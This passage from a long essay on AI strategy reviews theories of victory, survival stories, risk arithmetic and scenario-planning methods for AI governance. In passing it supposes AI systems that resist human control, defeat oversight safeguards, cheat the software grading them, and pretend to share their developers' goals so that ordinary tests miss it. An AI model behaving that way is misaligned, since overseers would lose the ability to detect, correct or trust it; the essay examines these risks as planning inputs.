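In 2024 Convergence Analysis proposed criteria for judging such routes. The end state has to be secure, meaning that existential risk is negligible and stays so for a very long time. It also has to keep humanity's options open, meaning that people remain able to work out what a good future would be and move towards it, even if the end state is not yet good. A stable dictatorship might prevent extinction for ten thousand years and still fail this second criterion, as would a mediocre future that nobody could change.

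The strategy for getting there has to be plausible and consist of actions people can take. Convergence Analysis' example of an implausible strategy is persuading all the major AI companies to stop voluntarily at the same time. The fourth route in the table doesn't meet the second requirement, at least in its first step, because that step depends on luck.

Keeping options open reduces security, because people who can leave a secure state whenever they like can also leave it by mistake. For example, a treaty that lets each generation reconsider a dangerous technology also gives each generation a chance to make the wrong decision.

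The last criterion is that a theory of victory should meet all the others in every plausible scenario. Hardly any single plan will, so Convergence Analysis suggests that a robust theory will probably be a set of conditionals, with an end state and a strategy for each scenario. For the foundation, this might mean emergency measures if the technology arrives early and an inspectorate if it arrives late.

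But the foundation has to commit its money before it knows which condition holds. A set of conditionals can also pass the test too easily, since even "do whatever works in the scenario you are in" would qualify. A useful set specifies what to do now, how people will learn in time which condition holds, and what it costs to keep each option open until then.

For the first of these, Convergence Analysis recommends measures that support several theories of victory, such as building up the organisations that govern AI. If few such measures exist, it may be better to concentrate on one theory or a few compatible ones. Training specialists might suit the foundation, provided the same people could staff either an emergency programme or an inspectorate.

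### The arithmetic of lasting security

Convergence Analysis argues that societies cannot keep managing existential risk without making it negligible, because a single failure is final and even a modest risk becomes a near-certainty if it continues for long enough. Societies do manage most other dangers this way. Thousands of people die on the roads every year, for example, and governments respond with better roads and cars.

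Let *r* be the annual risk of existential catastrophe, and assume it is constant. The chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 1%, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance for five centuries is less than 1%.

Now suppose that the risk is 1% in the first year and shrinks by 5% each year, to 0.95%, then about 0.90%, and so on. Added up for ever, these annual risks come to 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 20%. The chance of catastrophe over all time is a little lower, about 18%, because humanity can only suffer a final catastrophe once. The rate of decline matters a great deal:

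| Annual risk | Catastrophe within 100 years | Catastrophe over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 1% at first, shrinking by 1% a year | 47% | 63% |
| 1% at first, shrinking by 5% a year | 18% | 18% |
| Constant one in a million | 0.01% | Practically certain |

The bottom row supports a reply to the claim that risk must keep falling. At a constant annual risk of one in a million, the average wait for a catastrophe is a million years, so someone who had achieved that rate could reasonably turn to other problems. On this view, nearly all the difficulty lies in reaching a very low rate, and whether it keeps falling afterwards hardly matters.

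The reply's arithmetic is correct but assumes a constant rate. Nuclear risk might have been tolerably low after the Soviet Union collapsed if it had kept falling, but it didn't. A theory of victory that relies on a constant tiny risk needs to explain what would keep the risk that low as governments and technologies change.

Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The low end of that range is too lenient, because an expected 500 years to failure means an annual risk of 0.2% and about an 18% chance of catastrophe in the first century. To keep the risk over a century below 1%, the annual risk would have to be about 0.01%. That might be low enough for an end state that only needs to last while humanity plans something better.

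Nobody can measure these annual risks, and the risks in different years may not be independent. Planners can still use the calculation to ask, of any proposed end state, what would make the annual risk lower in its fiftieth year than in its first.

### The nuclear proposals of the 1940s

People proposed theories of victory for an earlier existential risk, nuclear weapons, in the few years when only the United States had them. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to bring the American and Soviet governments together before an arms race could begin. According to Convergence Analysis, he interested President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt deferred to Winston Churchill, and Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly.

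Bertrand Russell took a harsher line in "The Bomb and Civilization", written shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He wanted an international authority to have sole power to make nuclear weapons, with control of all uranium and an army to guard it. He suggested that the United States bring this about by using its temporary superiority to insist that every country disarm except itself and close allies that shared their military secrets. If one or two wars proved necessary, he expected them to be brief.

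Albert Einstein rejected preventive war. He argued that no military leader thought the Soviet Union would surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, and that even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. He wanted a federal world government, which the Soviet bloc could join later if it refused at first. Edward Teller, who later developed the hydrogen bomb, held a similar view for a time.

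Russell's proposal does quite well on two of the criteria. It specified what the American government should do, and a world authority with a monopoly might have made nuclear war very unlikely. But nobody could have removed such an authority if it became tyrannical. The strategy also wasn't robust, because it relied on the American nuclear monopoly, which ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. Bohr's approach kept more options open and avoided a war, but it wasn't robust either, because it required Stalin's agreement.

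Mutual deterrence followed. Convergence Analysis does not count it as existential security because it works only if leaders behave rationally enough. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Einstein had written that preventive war and a world of nuclear-armed states would both inevitably lead to a war that destroyed civilisation. So far he has been wrong about the second, but this is weaker evidence that deterrence is safe than it seems, because a world with a constant 1% annual risk of such a war would have about a 46% chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since the Soviet test.

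### Three candidates for AI

Convergence Analysis applies its criteria to three theories of victory for AI, without choosing between them. Two have counterparts in the 1940s.

Under a moratorium, countries would agree to prevent AI development beyond some threshold, indefinitely. If it held, it would be secure and would keep options open, since humanity would still have the benefits of weaker systems and could lift the ban after learning how to build stronger ones safely. But it may not be plausible, because a ban on AI would be harder to achieve than a ban on nuclear weapons. AI can also cure diseases and make money, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it. Enforcing the ban would require controlling access to the computing power used in training. In an essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed tracking every specialised chip sold and being willing to destroy an illegal data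 centre by airstrike.

If researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power, the threshold will eventually fall within reach of ordinary computers, and inspectors enforcing a permanent moratorium would have to control those too. A ban of ten or twenty years, to give safety research time, would avoid much of this problem, but it would be only the first stage of some other theory of victory.

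The second candidate, which Convergence Analysis calls an "AI leviathan", is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that could stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer of transformative AI might set it up alone, much as Russell wanted the United States to do, or several developers might set it up together. It could solve the moratorium's enforcement problem, but any mistake in its design might be permanent. Samuel Hammond has argued for a "bounded" leviathan that humans could still control, though whoever controlled it could also misuse it. The proposal doesn't specify who would build the system or how they would find out what humanity wanted from it.

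Convergence Analysis adds that a leviathan isn't worth attempting if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without one. This seems to be the wrong comparison. If the two failures are equally bad, planners should compare the chance of harmful goals with the chance that the moratorium fails. For example, if there is a 30% chance that the AI's goals are harmful and a 20% chance that the moratorium succeeds, planners following Convergence Analysis's rule would avoid the leviathan, although it would work 70% of the time and the moratorium only 20%.

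The remaining candidate is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and companies would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as better biosecurity and cybersecurity, and hold back those that favour attack, until defence had a lasting advantage. Nuclear strategists had no equivalent, since one nuclear weapon cannot block another. The end state would be secure without permanently ruling out any technology. Governments would also know roughly how to pursue it, by funding defensive research, rewarding companies for it and prohibiting some offensive work. But companies seeking profit will not reliably choose the right projects, and even experts often cannot tell in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. Convergence Analysis thinks defensive acceleration may work better as a complement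 to another strategy, such as a moratorium.

None of the three theories of victory is robust alone. A moratorium does not depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI, but it needs the great powers to cooperate. A leviathan might not need their cooperation, but it fails if nobody solves the control problem. Defensive acceleration depends on whether defence can keep up with attack, which is partly determined by physics and biology rather than policy. A conditional plan could combine the three, for example by restricting the most dangerous systems while control remains unsolved and funding defence throughout.

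### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the same question from the other side. They start with an argument for doom that has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one premise must be false. They use "survive" loosely, to exclude near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as well as extinction, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. They describe four main "survival stories":

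- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Critics of arguments for AI risk often call the paths to destruction speculative. Cappelen and colleagues want those critics to say which survival story they rely on, because each story has its own obstacles.

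The obstacle to a technical plateau is that AI systems may help improve AI systems, so each advance could speed up the next. Even if progress stopped short of superhuman intelligence, millions of human-level systems could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Some researchers see reasons to expect a plateau, because they think that current methods cannot produce real planning or that developers will run out of human-written data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such limits may matter for decades but probably not for millennia.

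A cultural plateau requires wide agreement that AI is an existential threat. Every developer must then give up large rewards while fearing that a rival will not. An accident may be one of the more plausible causes of a ban, but it would have to be large enough to frighten people, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on some feature that engineers could fix. Small accidents are likely but rarely lead to bans. No government has banned cars, for example, even though they kill more than a million people a year. Large accidents are less likely.

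Alignment, in this sense, only requires AI to be indifferent enough to leave humanity alone. But AI systems may compete with humans for energy and materials, and may resist human control. Commercial pressure also works against indifference. If a company built an AI that flew off into space and harmed nobody, the company would resume developing one it could use.

The case against oversight is that every safeguard has some weak point, such as a tired operator or a shutdown switch that sticks, so each year carries a small chance of failure, and these chances add up over thousands of years. Better AI could also improve the safeguards, but critics of oversight expect safety to fall behind at times, whenever systems gain some new ability, and one such period could be enough for a failure. This argument is strong against oversight that never improves, but weaker if each period of danger is shorter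 or milder than the one before, because shrinking risks can add up to a finite total.

To estimate the probability of doom, Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, all of which must fail. They estimate the chance that the first layer fails, then the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on, and multiply the results. The table shows the chance of success that several imaginary people might give each story, assuming that the ones above it have failed:

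| Story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

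For the alignment fan, the probability of doom is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Someone who gives each story between 5% and 25% gets a probability of doom between about 32% and 81%. (The preprint gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.316.) The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates of doom differ by a factor of 6,561, but their estimates of survival differ by a factor of only about three.

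The authors conclude that the probability of doom is significant, at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must still give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens, to keep the probability of doom down to 5%. That arithmetic is correct, but the 5% estimate rests on their judgement of the obstacles, because the calculation can produce almost any answer depending on the probabilities used.

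It is also easy to misuse. The word "given" matters because the same cause could defeat several layers at once. A race between countries could prevent a ban, rush alignment work and weaken oversight. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing but all four always failed together, doom would be 50% likely, not 6.25%. The result also depends on how many layers are counted. Adding "some other survival story" with a 50% chance of failing would halve everyone's probability of doom, and people tend to overrate options they have not examined.

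The four stories imply very different actions. A technical plateau would require very little of people, so it is hardly a theory of victory. Oversight requires monitoring and accident prevention. Alignment requires technical research and perhaps treating AI systems well, so that they have less reason for conflict. Preventing accidents could make a cultural plateau less likely. A safety measure might stop an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, leaving nobody alarmed enough to ban further research, and a stronger system might then destroy humanity in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they suggest that those who hope for a ban should put more effort into using accidents to bring one about, and may have reason to prefer holding companies liable afterwards over requiring licences beforehand.

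### Problems with a positive goal

Convergence Analysis thinks that a positive goal makes strategy easier and more coherent. It compares this to chess, where a beginner can learn one standard arrangement of pieces instead of memorising every opening trap. But a beginner who sets up that arrangement without watching the opponent will still fall into some of the traps. Planners attached to an end state may likewise stop looking for ways it could fail. The remedy is to use the theory of victory to choose a direction and the threat models to look for weaknesses at each stage.

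It is also harder to describe lasting success than lasting failure. A commenter on *What success looks like* observed that extinction is easy to imagine as a stable outcome because it is permanent, but was less sure what a truly stable success would be. Insisting on a detailed end state may produce one that is precise but wrong. In the 1940s, several brilliant people thought the world had to choose between world government and ruin, but it then went decades with neither. If governments had acted on Russell's version of this view, they might have fought a war to escape a danger that could have been managed less violently. The harder a strategy is to reverse, the stronger the case for waiting before committing to one end state.

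Groups may also want incompatible things. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes people working towards helpful AI assistants, autonomous AIs, enhanced human brains, or a world without transformative AI. No single world would satisfy all four. Convergence Analysis hopes that stating such goals openly will reduce the number of strategies that undermine one another. It might, but it could also divide allies, since people who agree on a safety standard may stop cooperating once they learn why the others want it. They can often avoid this by starting with measures that several theories of victory share, just as the trustees with different forecasts could still sign the same grants.

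Convergence Analysis says that groups should publish their theories of victory "when appropriate". This qualification matters most for plans that involve getting ahead of everyone else. If a government announces that it intends to build the first transformative AI and use it to stop all others, it gives its rivals a good reason to hurry.

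## Choosing the uncertainties and building the scenarios

Once participants agree on what counts as success, they need possible futures in which to test their strategies. Nearly everything about the next fifty years is uncertain, but an exercise can vary only a few things, so planners have to decide which uncertainties to leave out.

Planners will find plenty of conflicting advice on how to build scenarios. Amorim Varum and Melo, in *Directions in Scenario Planning Literature*, surveyed 101 articles and reported earlier complaints of "methodological chaos" and a worry that most scenario methods had never been adequately tested. Planners therefore have to judge a method mainly by whether its reasoning suits their decision.

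### Strategic parameters

Convergence Analysis calls the uncertainties that a planner varies "strategic parameters", a term it took from the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. In that literature review, Matthijs Maas defines them as features of the world that significantly determine what kind of challenge AI governance faces, and therefore which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial. Common examples are when transformative AI will arrive, how quickly its abilities will grow, and how hard it is to align. Maas says that different views of these parameters underlie different approaches to governance. When two people recommend different strategies, it often helps to ask what each assumes about them.

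A parameter is worth varying if a different value would change the best strategy. The foundation's best grant depends on the arrival date, so that date is worth varying. The number of people the technology could kill might not change which grant is best. If a deadlier technology doubled every entry in the foundation's table, the ranking of the grants would stay the same. The death toll would matter for a different decision, such as whether to spend the money on the danger from this technology or on another danger.

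The outcome of each chosen uncertainty must also still be unknown. Predetermined elements belong in every scenario, and some uncertainties are resolved while planners are still working. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its first list of parameters included the American presidential election of November 2024. The result was known before the think tank finished, so it had to treat that result as given in its scenarios.

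Planners should also ask whether the decision-maker can influence a parameter's value. If the decision-maker can choose the value, the parameter is a strategy. Convergence Analysis points out that one actor may be able to change a feature that another has to accept. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, asked 272 experts to estimate harms over five years in two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations carry on as they are, and in the other they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A small charity could treat these as futures that other people will choose between, but a large government could not, because the difference between them is partly its own policy.

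The hardest cases are parameters that the decision-maker can influence but not control. The foundation cannot decide whether the great powers cooperate, but a respected inspectorate might make cooperation somewhat more likely. The trustees will undervalue the inspectorate if they treat cooperation as entirely outside their influence, and overvalue it if they assume they can bring cooperation about. They can keep cooperation as a parameter and record separately how much each grant might change the odds.

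### Scenarios with one parameter

The simplest exercises vary one parameter. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, varies how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. As Convergence Analysis recounts, the company wanted to develop better techniques for making AI systems safer and better tests of how safe they are. In the optimistic case, the techniques would help developers train beneficial systems, and the tests would show that the systems were safe. In the intermediate case, the techniques might be what prevented a catastrophe. In the pessimistic case, the techniques would fail, and the tests would help convince other people that the problem could not be solved.

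In the same year, Korinek varied the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. His article *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* has three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five years. These timelines start in 2023, so anyone who reuses the scenarios now needs to update the dates.

A busy minister can remember three scenarios and see how they differ. But the planner must make assumptions about everything the scenarios leave out, often without stating them. If Korinek's readers are told only that AGI arrives in five years, one may picture a single company controlling it and another may picture ten governments racing. They could then disagree about policy without noticing that they are imagining different futures.

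### Scenarios with two parameters

A two-by-two grid uses only the extremes of each parameter, but planners can also include intermediate values. Convergence Analysis, for example, combines Korinek's three arrival dates with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty to make nine scenarios.

A grid can reveal effects that neither parameter shows alone. The invented scores below, where higher is better, adapt an example from Convergence Analysis:

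| | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to align | 6 | 8 |
| AI is hard to align | 4 | 0 |

Delaying AGI would be harmful if AI is easy to align, because people would get the benefits later, but valuable if AI is hard to align. A planner who looked only at dates would miss this and prefer late arrival, which scores an average of 5 across the two rows, compared with 4 for early arrival.

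*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* applies such a grid to three real proposals. Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI and help trustworthy developers stay ahead. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over AI development and tries to gain a dominant lead. Under a global moratorium, countries halt the most advanced work to gain time. These are broadly the preferred strategies at the two ends of the timescale:

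| Difficulty of alignment | AI arrives in under 5 years | AI arrives in over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

The difficulty of alignment matters a great deal to the recommendation if AI is less than five years away, but does not change it if AI is more than 20 years away. So whether a parameter passes the first test can depend on the value of another parameter. A planner who assumed late arrival from the start would wrongly conclude that difficulty was not worth studying.

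The recommendations assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* acknowledges that the second assumption is unrealistic. Someone who thinks a race for dominance would probably start a war should give less weight to strategic advantage in every cell.

The arrival date also depends partly on the strategy. A national project to gain a lead would probably speed up AI development. A government that expects AI in 25 years and starts such a project might get it in 15, and end up in a different column from the one it planned for. The grid is still useful, but the government needs to count this acceleration as a disadvantage of the strategy.

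### When there are too many combinations

Planners can reason directly about every scenario only if there are few of them. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit at four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take.

Hua and Belfield reached this limit when they studied whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law effectively as AI develops. They used five variables: which inputs matter most to progress, the speed of progress, the capability of the systems, the number of leading developers, and the type of developers and relations between them. The first four have three values each. The last has six, because it combines whether the developers are companies or states with whether they compete or cooperate. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. An earlier version from CSER, a Cambridge research centre, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition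 Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), also included the technical architecture of the systems. A sixth variable with three values would have raised the total to 1,458.

Hua and Belfield evaluated the law against each variable separately, which requires 18 judgements instead of 486. A regulator can learn from this which single developments to worry about, but not which combinations. The 2022 version concluded that the law would remain a strong means of control in some scenarios and could be much weaker in others.

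Suppose a competition case takes five years. If AI develops quickly but dozens of firms are competing, a late ruling may do little harm because no firm dominates. If one firm dominates but progress is slow, the ruling still arrives in time. A regulator who considered speed and the number of firms separately might think both problems manageable, and then act too late when one firm dominated a fast-moving market. Judging the variables one at a time is safe only if they do not interact in this way, and planners have to examine at least some combinations to find out.

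### Ruling out inconsistent combinations

General morphological analysis narrows down a large number of possible scenarios by removing the inconsistent ones. Planners list the parameters and their values, then check whether each pair of values from different parameters could occur together. They discard every scenario that contains an impossible pair and group the rest into a few types. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Norway has used the method for security planning, and the British government has used it for its AI scenarios for 2030.

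The foundation could use these four parameters:

| Parameter | Possible values |
|---|---|
| When the technology arrives | Within 5 years; in 5 to 15 years; later |
| Who develops it first | One of the two existing laboratories; a new laboratory; a small group using ordinary equipment |
| Relations between the great powers | Cooperative; hostile |
| Treaty banning dangerous uses | Signed; not signed |

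These give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. A new laboratory would take eight years to build, so it cannot be the first to develop the technology within five years. That rules out one of the nine pairs of values for the first two parameters, leaving eight. Suppose the trustees also decide that hostile powers would never sign a treaty. That rules out one of the four pairs for the last two parameters, leaving three. Any of the eight pairs can occur with any of the three, so 8 × 3 = 24 combinations remain.

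The first exclusion rests on a construction time that the trustees can check. The second is a guess, and probably a bad one, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while they were still hostile. Without the second exclusion, the trustees would have 32 combinations, so this guess has removed a quarter of them, including the futures where a treaty might be most valuable. Planners should therefore write down the reason for each exclusion and allow people who disagree to restore the missing scenarios.

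Checking pairs takes far less work than checking whole scenarios, because adding a parameter multiplies the number of scenarios but only adds to the number of pairs. However, it can miss contradictions among three values when any two of them are compatible, so planners also need to check some groups of three.

### From 15 million combinations to four scenarios

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies a computer-aided version of the method to AI. It uses 14 parameters, including the arrival date, the dominant type of risk, the leading region and the strength of international governance. Four parameters have four values each and the other ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper reports 47 values, but the counts above and the paper's own table of results both give 46.) A full consistency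 check would involve only 981 pairs of values.

The researchers surveyed AI specialists, risk analysts and members of online forums on AI safety. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each value was and 42 for how much impact it would have. They averaged the ratings for each pair of values and grouped pairs with similar scores using K-means, a standard algorithm that lets the user choose the number of groups. The study ended with four scenarios, each with a written description: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

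The main advantage is that the four scenarios draw on many more parameters than any grid could hold. But the likelihoods behind them are ratings of how plausible each value seemed, and a planner should not use them as probabilities. Respondents gave arrival in under 20 years a likelihood of 42%, arrival in 20 to 40 years 66%, and arrival after more than 40 years 43%. These add up to 151%, although only one of the three can happen.

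Kilian and colleagues also found correlations between the parameters of up to 0.99, where 1 means that two things always move together. One of these was between the arrival date and the type of organisation that develops AI, though it is hard to see why those two would be so closely linked in the real world. The researchers scored the arrival date by averaging the ratings for all three periods, so a respondent who rated every period as likely would get a high score whatever date they expected. The correlations may therefore mostly show that some people give higher ratings than others.

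In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) classify the study by Kilian and colleagues as cross-impact analysis, the technique Gordon and Helmer developed at RAND. But that technique depends on judgements about how one event changes the chance of another. The survey did not collect such judgements, because it told respondents to rate each value independently.

### Mapping causes

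In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), Clarke and colleagues instead modeled the debate about catastrophic AI risk as a diagram of its main hypotheses and how each affects the others. The diagram builds on an earlier one by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main points of disagreement. Convergence Analysis counts 26 parameters in the model, each with its own smaller model. The diagram ends with the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, which describes one part of the project, calls these the model's principal outputs. A software version can also include probability estimates.

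A similar model for the foundation might have an arrow from great-power relations to the treaty. Suppose the trustees think a treaty is 40% likely if the powers cooperate and 5% likely if they are hostile. If cooperation is 50% likely, the chance of a treaty is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 22.5%. A diplomatic programme that raised the chance of cooperation to 60% would raise the chance of a treaty to 26%. The trustees can trace the programme's effect through the rest of the diagram to the chance of catastrophe. They can also treat a treaty among hostile powers as unlikely but possible, instead of having to rule it out or treat it as an ordinary case.

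Other researchers have built similar models. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees, which break a failure down into the combinations of events that would cause it, and adds interventions that might prevent it. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees may be too simple on their own, because AI risks also depend on interactions between technical, economic and political factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks as Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event depends only on the events with arrows leading directly to it, as in the treaty example.

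Convergence Analysis likes the direct link between strategies and threat models in the diagram by Clarke and colleagues, but thinks the approach is fragile. The planner has to get the structure right at the start, and omitting an arrow, even by accident, amounts to claiming that one thing has no direct effect on another. Feedback is also awkward to represent. In an arms race, each side speeds up because the other does, but the arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop. The modeller has to divide the race into periods, so that one side's speed this year affects the other's speed next year.

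Under deep uncertainty, the trustees may also disagree about the 40% and the 5%. They can still use the diagram without numbers to find out which arrow they disagree about. To get a short set of scenarios from it, they can fix two or three of the most important parameters and work out what follows.

### How one think tank selected its scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations published an unusually full account of its choices. Its staff began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions on policy, investment or research, then cut them to nine, looking for parameters that were as causally independent as possible. They dropped some as too far "upstream", meaning that they mattered mainly through their effects on other parameters. For example, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would matter chiefly by disrupting the supply of AI chips and intensifying the rivalry with the United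 States. They dropped others, such as job losses, as "downstream", because they mostly followed from what AI could do.

Each of the nine remaining parameters was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The staff then looked for pairs and groups of three that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. They gave four examples:

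| Excluded combination | Reason |
|---|---|
| One developer leads all others by a year, the American lead over China is under a year, and there is no treaty | The first two conflict unless an international project is in the lead |
| The United States and China are in an AI arms race, but AI has not automated AI research | Governments would not see AI as urgent enough |
| Nobody knows how to align very advanced AI, and AI has not automated AI research | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
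| Powerful AI models are freely available, and nobody misuses them on a large scale | Misuse is more relevant to policymakers |

These four rules alone would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The first rule shows why planners need to check conditions in groups of three, because any two of its conditions can hold together but not all three. It also shows how yes-or-no questions can leave out possibilities, since a question about the size of the American lead has no obvious place for a Chinese lead.

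The last two rules are riskier. If alignment doesn't matter in futures without automated research, planners can treat "solved" and "unsolved" as the same scenario. If they delete the unsolved cases instead, they keep only the futures in which researchers have solved a very hard problem despite slow progress. In the think tank's published "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls and AI systems still learn to cheat the software that grades them. Plateau seems to be one of the unsolved cases that this rule deletes, so the think tank cannot have applied the rule strictly.

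The last rule removes futures that the think tank does not consider unlikely. This could bias a comparison of policies, because these are the futures in which a ban on freely available AI models would be harmful and unnecessary. The published set partly offsets this by including an ending in which such models spread widely without a disaster.

After grouping the remaining combinations into about ten stories, the think tank asked 20 outside experts for comments. It had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of the experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so it wrote both endings. The final version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each:

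- **Plateau:** AI reaches technical limits and remains useful mainly for narrow tasks.
- **Big AI:** a few companies sell capable AI agents and gain great economic power.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious AI incident slows development.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete for a decisive lead.
- **Take-off:** automated research leads to artificial superintelligence.

The website introduces the scenarios using two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer or several dominate. This makes the scenarios easier to remember, but two yes-or-no variables can distinguish only four cases, so readers need the other parameters to see why there are five. An upstream event that was dropped from the list of parameters can still appear in the stories, as an invasion of Taiwan does in one of the Arms Race endings.

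### Signs of a poor set of scenarios

Arranging three scenarios from good to bad encourages people to treat the middle one as the forecast. The survey by Kilian and colleagues may show this effect. Respondents rated the middle period most likely for the arrival of advanced AI, and rated intermediate values most likely for the speed of the transition and for how widely the technology would spread. They may have been right, but the researchers had also described the task as a choice among best, middle and worst options. In a planning meeting, one warning sign is that people start calling one scenario the "base case" and design every strategy for it.

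Some planners avoid this by writing two or four scenarios, but leaving out the middle can also be a mistake. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* argues that debates about AI already neglect intermediate cases. Moderately difficult alignment, for example, may be the case in which AI systems pretend to share their developers' goals and ordinary tests fail to detect it, though better methods would succeed. People are less likely to treat a middle scenario as a compromise between the others if it has a problem of its own, as this one does.

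Sometimes planners would choose the same strategy in every scenario. The strategy may be robust, or the planners may not have varied anything that could make it fail. For example, Anthropic's research programme was useful at all three levels of difficulty, but comparing those levels could not show whether building advanced AI to study its safety would speed up competition between companies. Planners can check for this problem by trying to write a plausible future in which the strategy does badly, or by simulating the strategy in many futures and building scenarios from the ones where it fails.

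Parameters that are not independent cause a different problem. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* suggests that if AI takes longer to arrive, its abilities will probably also grow more gradually. Two of the four scenarios in a grid of arrival date and speed of growth would then be hard to explain. In that case, planners should combine the two parameters into one axis and use the other axis for something else. They should not discard the unlikely combinations too quickly, however. A sudden jump in AI abilities after decades of slow progress is less likely than a gradual rise, but governments would probably be less prepared for it.

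Planners often turn to scenarios because they distrust expert forecasts, but expert opinion can also decide which scenarios they keep. Convergence Analysis objects that Kilian and colleagues' four scenarios are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts. If planners built scenarios only from the values that experts thought most likely, they could leave out the most dangerous scenarios. Respondents gave a very fast transition the highest impact of any value, 88 out of 100, but a likelihood of only 45.

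Planners have to rely on experts, but they can ask them for judgements that are easier to check. An engineer may not know when a technology will arrive but still know that a laboratory takes eight years to build. Planners should therefore exclude a combination when someone can explain why its parts cannot occur together, and keep it if the only objection is that most experts think it unlikely. This rule keeps unpopular scenarios on the list, but it does not help planners find futures that nobody has imagined.

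## Written narratives and tabletop exercises

A scenario built from parameters is only a list of values. In one of the foundation's combinations, an existing laboratory develops the technology within five years, while the great powers are hostile and have signed no treaty. Many histories fit that description. In one, the laboratory announces a breakthrough and a rival government steals the design six months later. In another, the rival steals the design before the laboratory finishes its work, and the laboratory discovers the theft only afterward. The foundation could wait for the announcement in the first history and still have time to pay for better security, but in the second it would have to pay before anyone knew there was something worth stealing.

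Planners can bring out such differences by writing the scenario as a dated sequence of events, as Kahn did with his accidental war, or by holding a tabletop exercise in which players decide what each actor does as the situation develops. Both methods make planners work out the order of events and what each actor knows when making a decision. An exercise can also let someone else choose the opponents' moves. A planner writing alone may give a rival government whatever move suits the story, whereas a person playing that government might sign the treaty and then cheat.

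### The making of AI 2027

The best-known recent narrative is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in April 2025. It describes the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The authors wrote it in chronological order, one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025. They then scrapped the full draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

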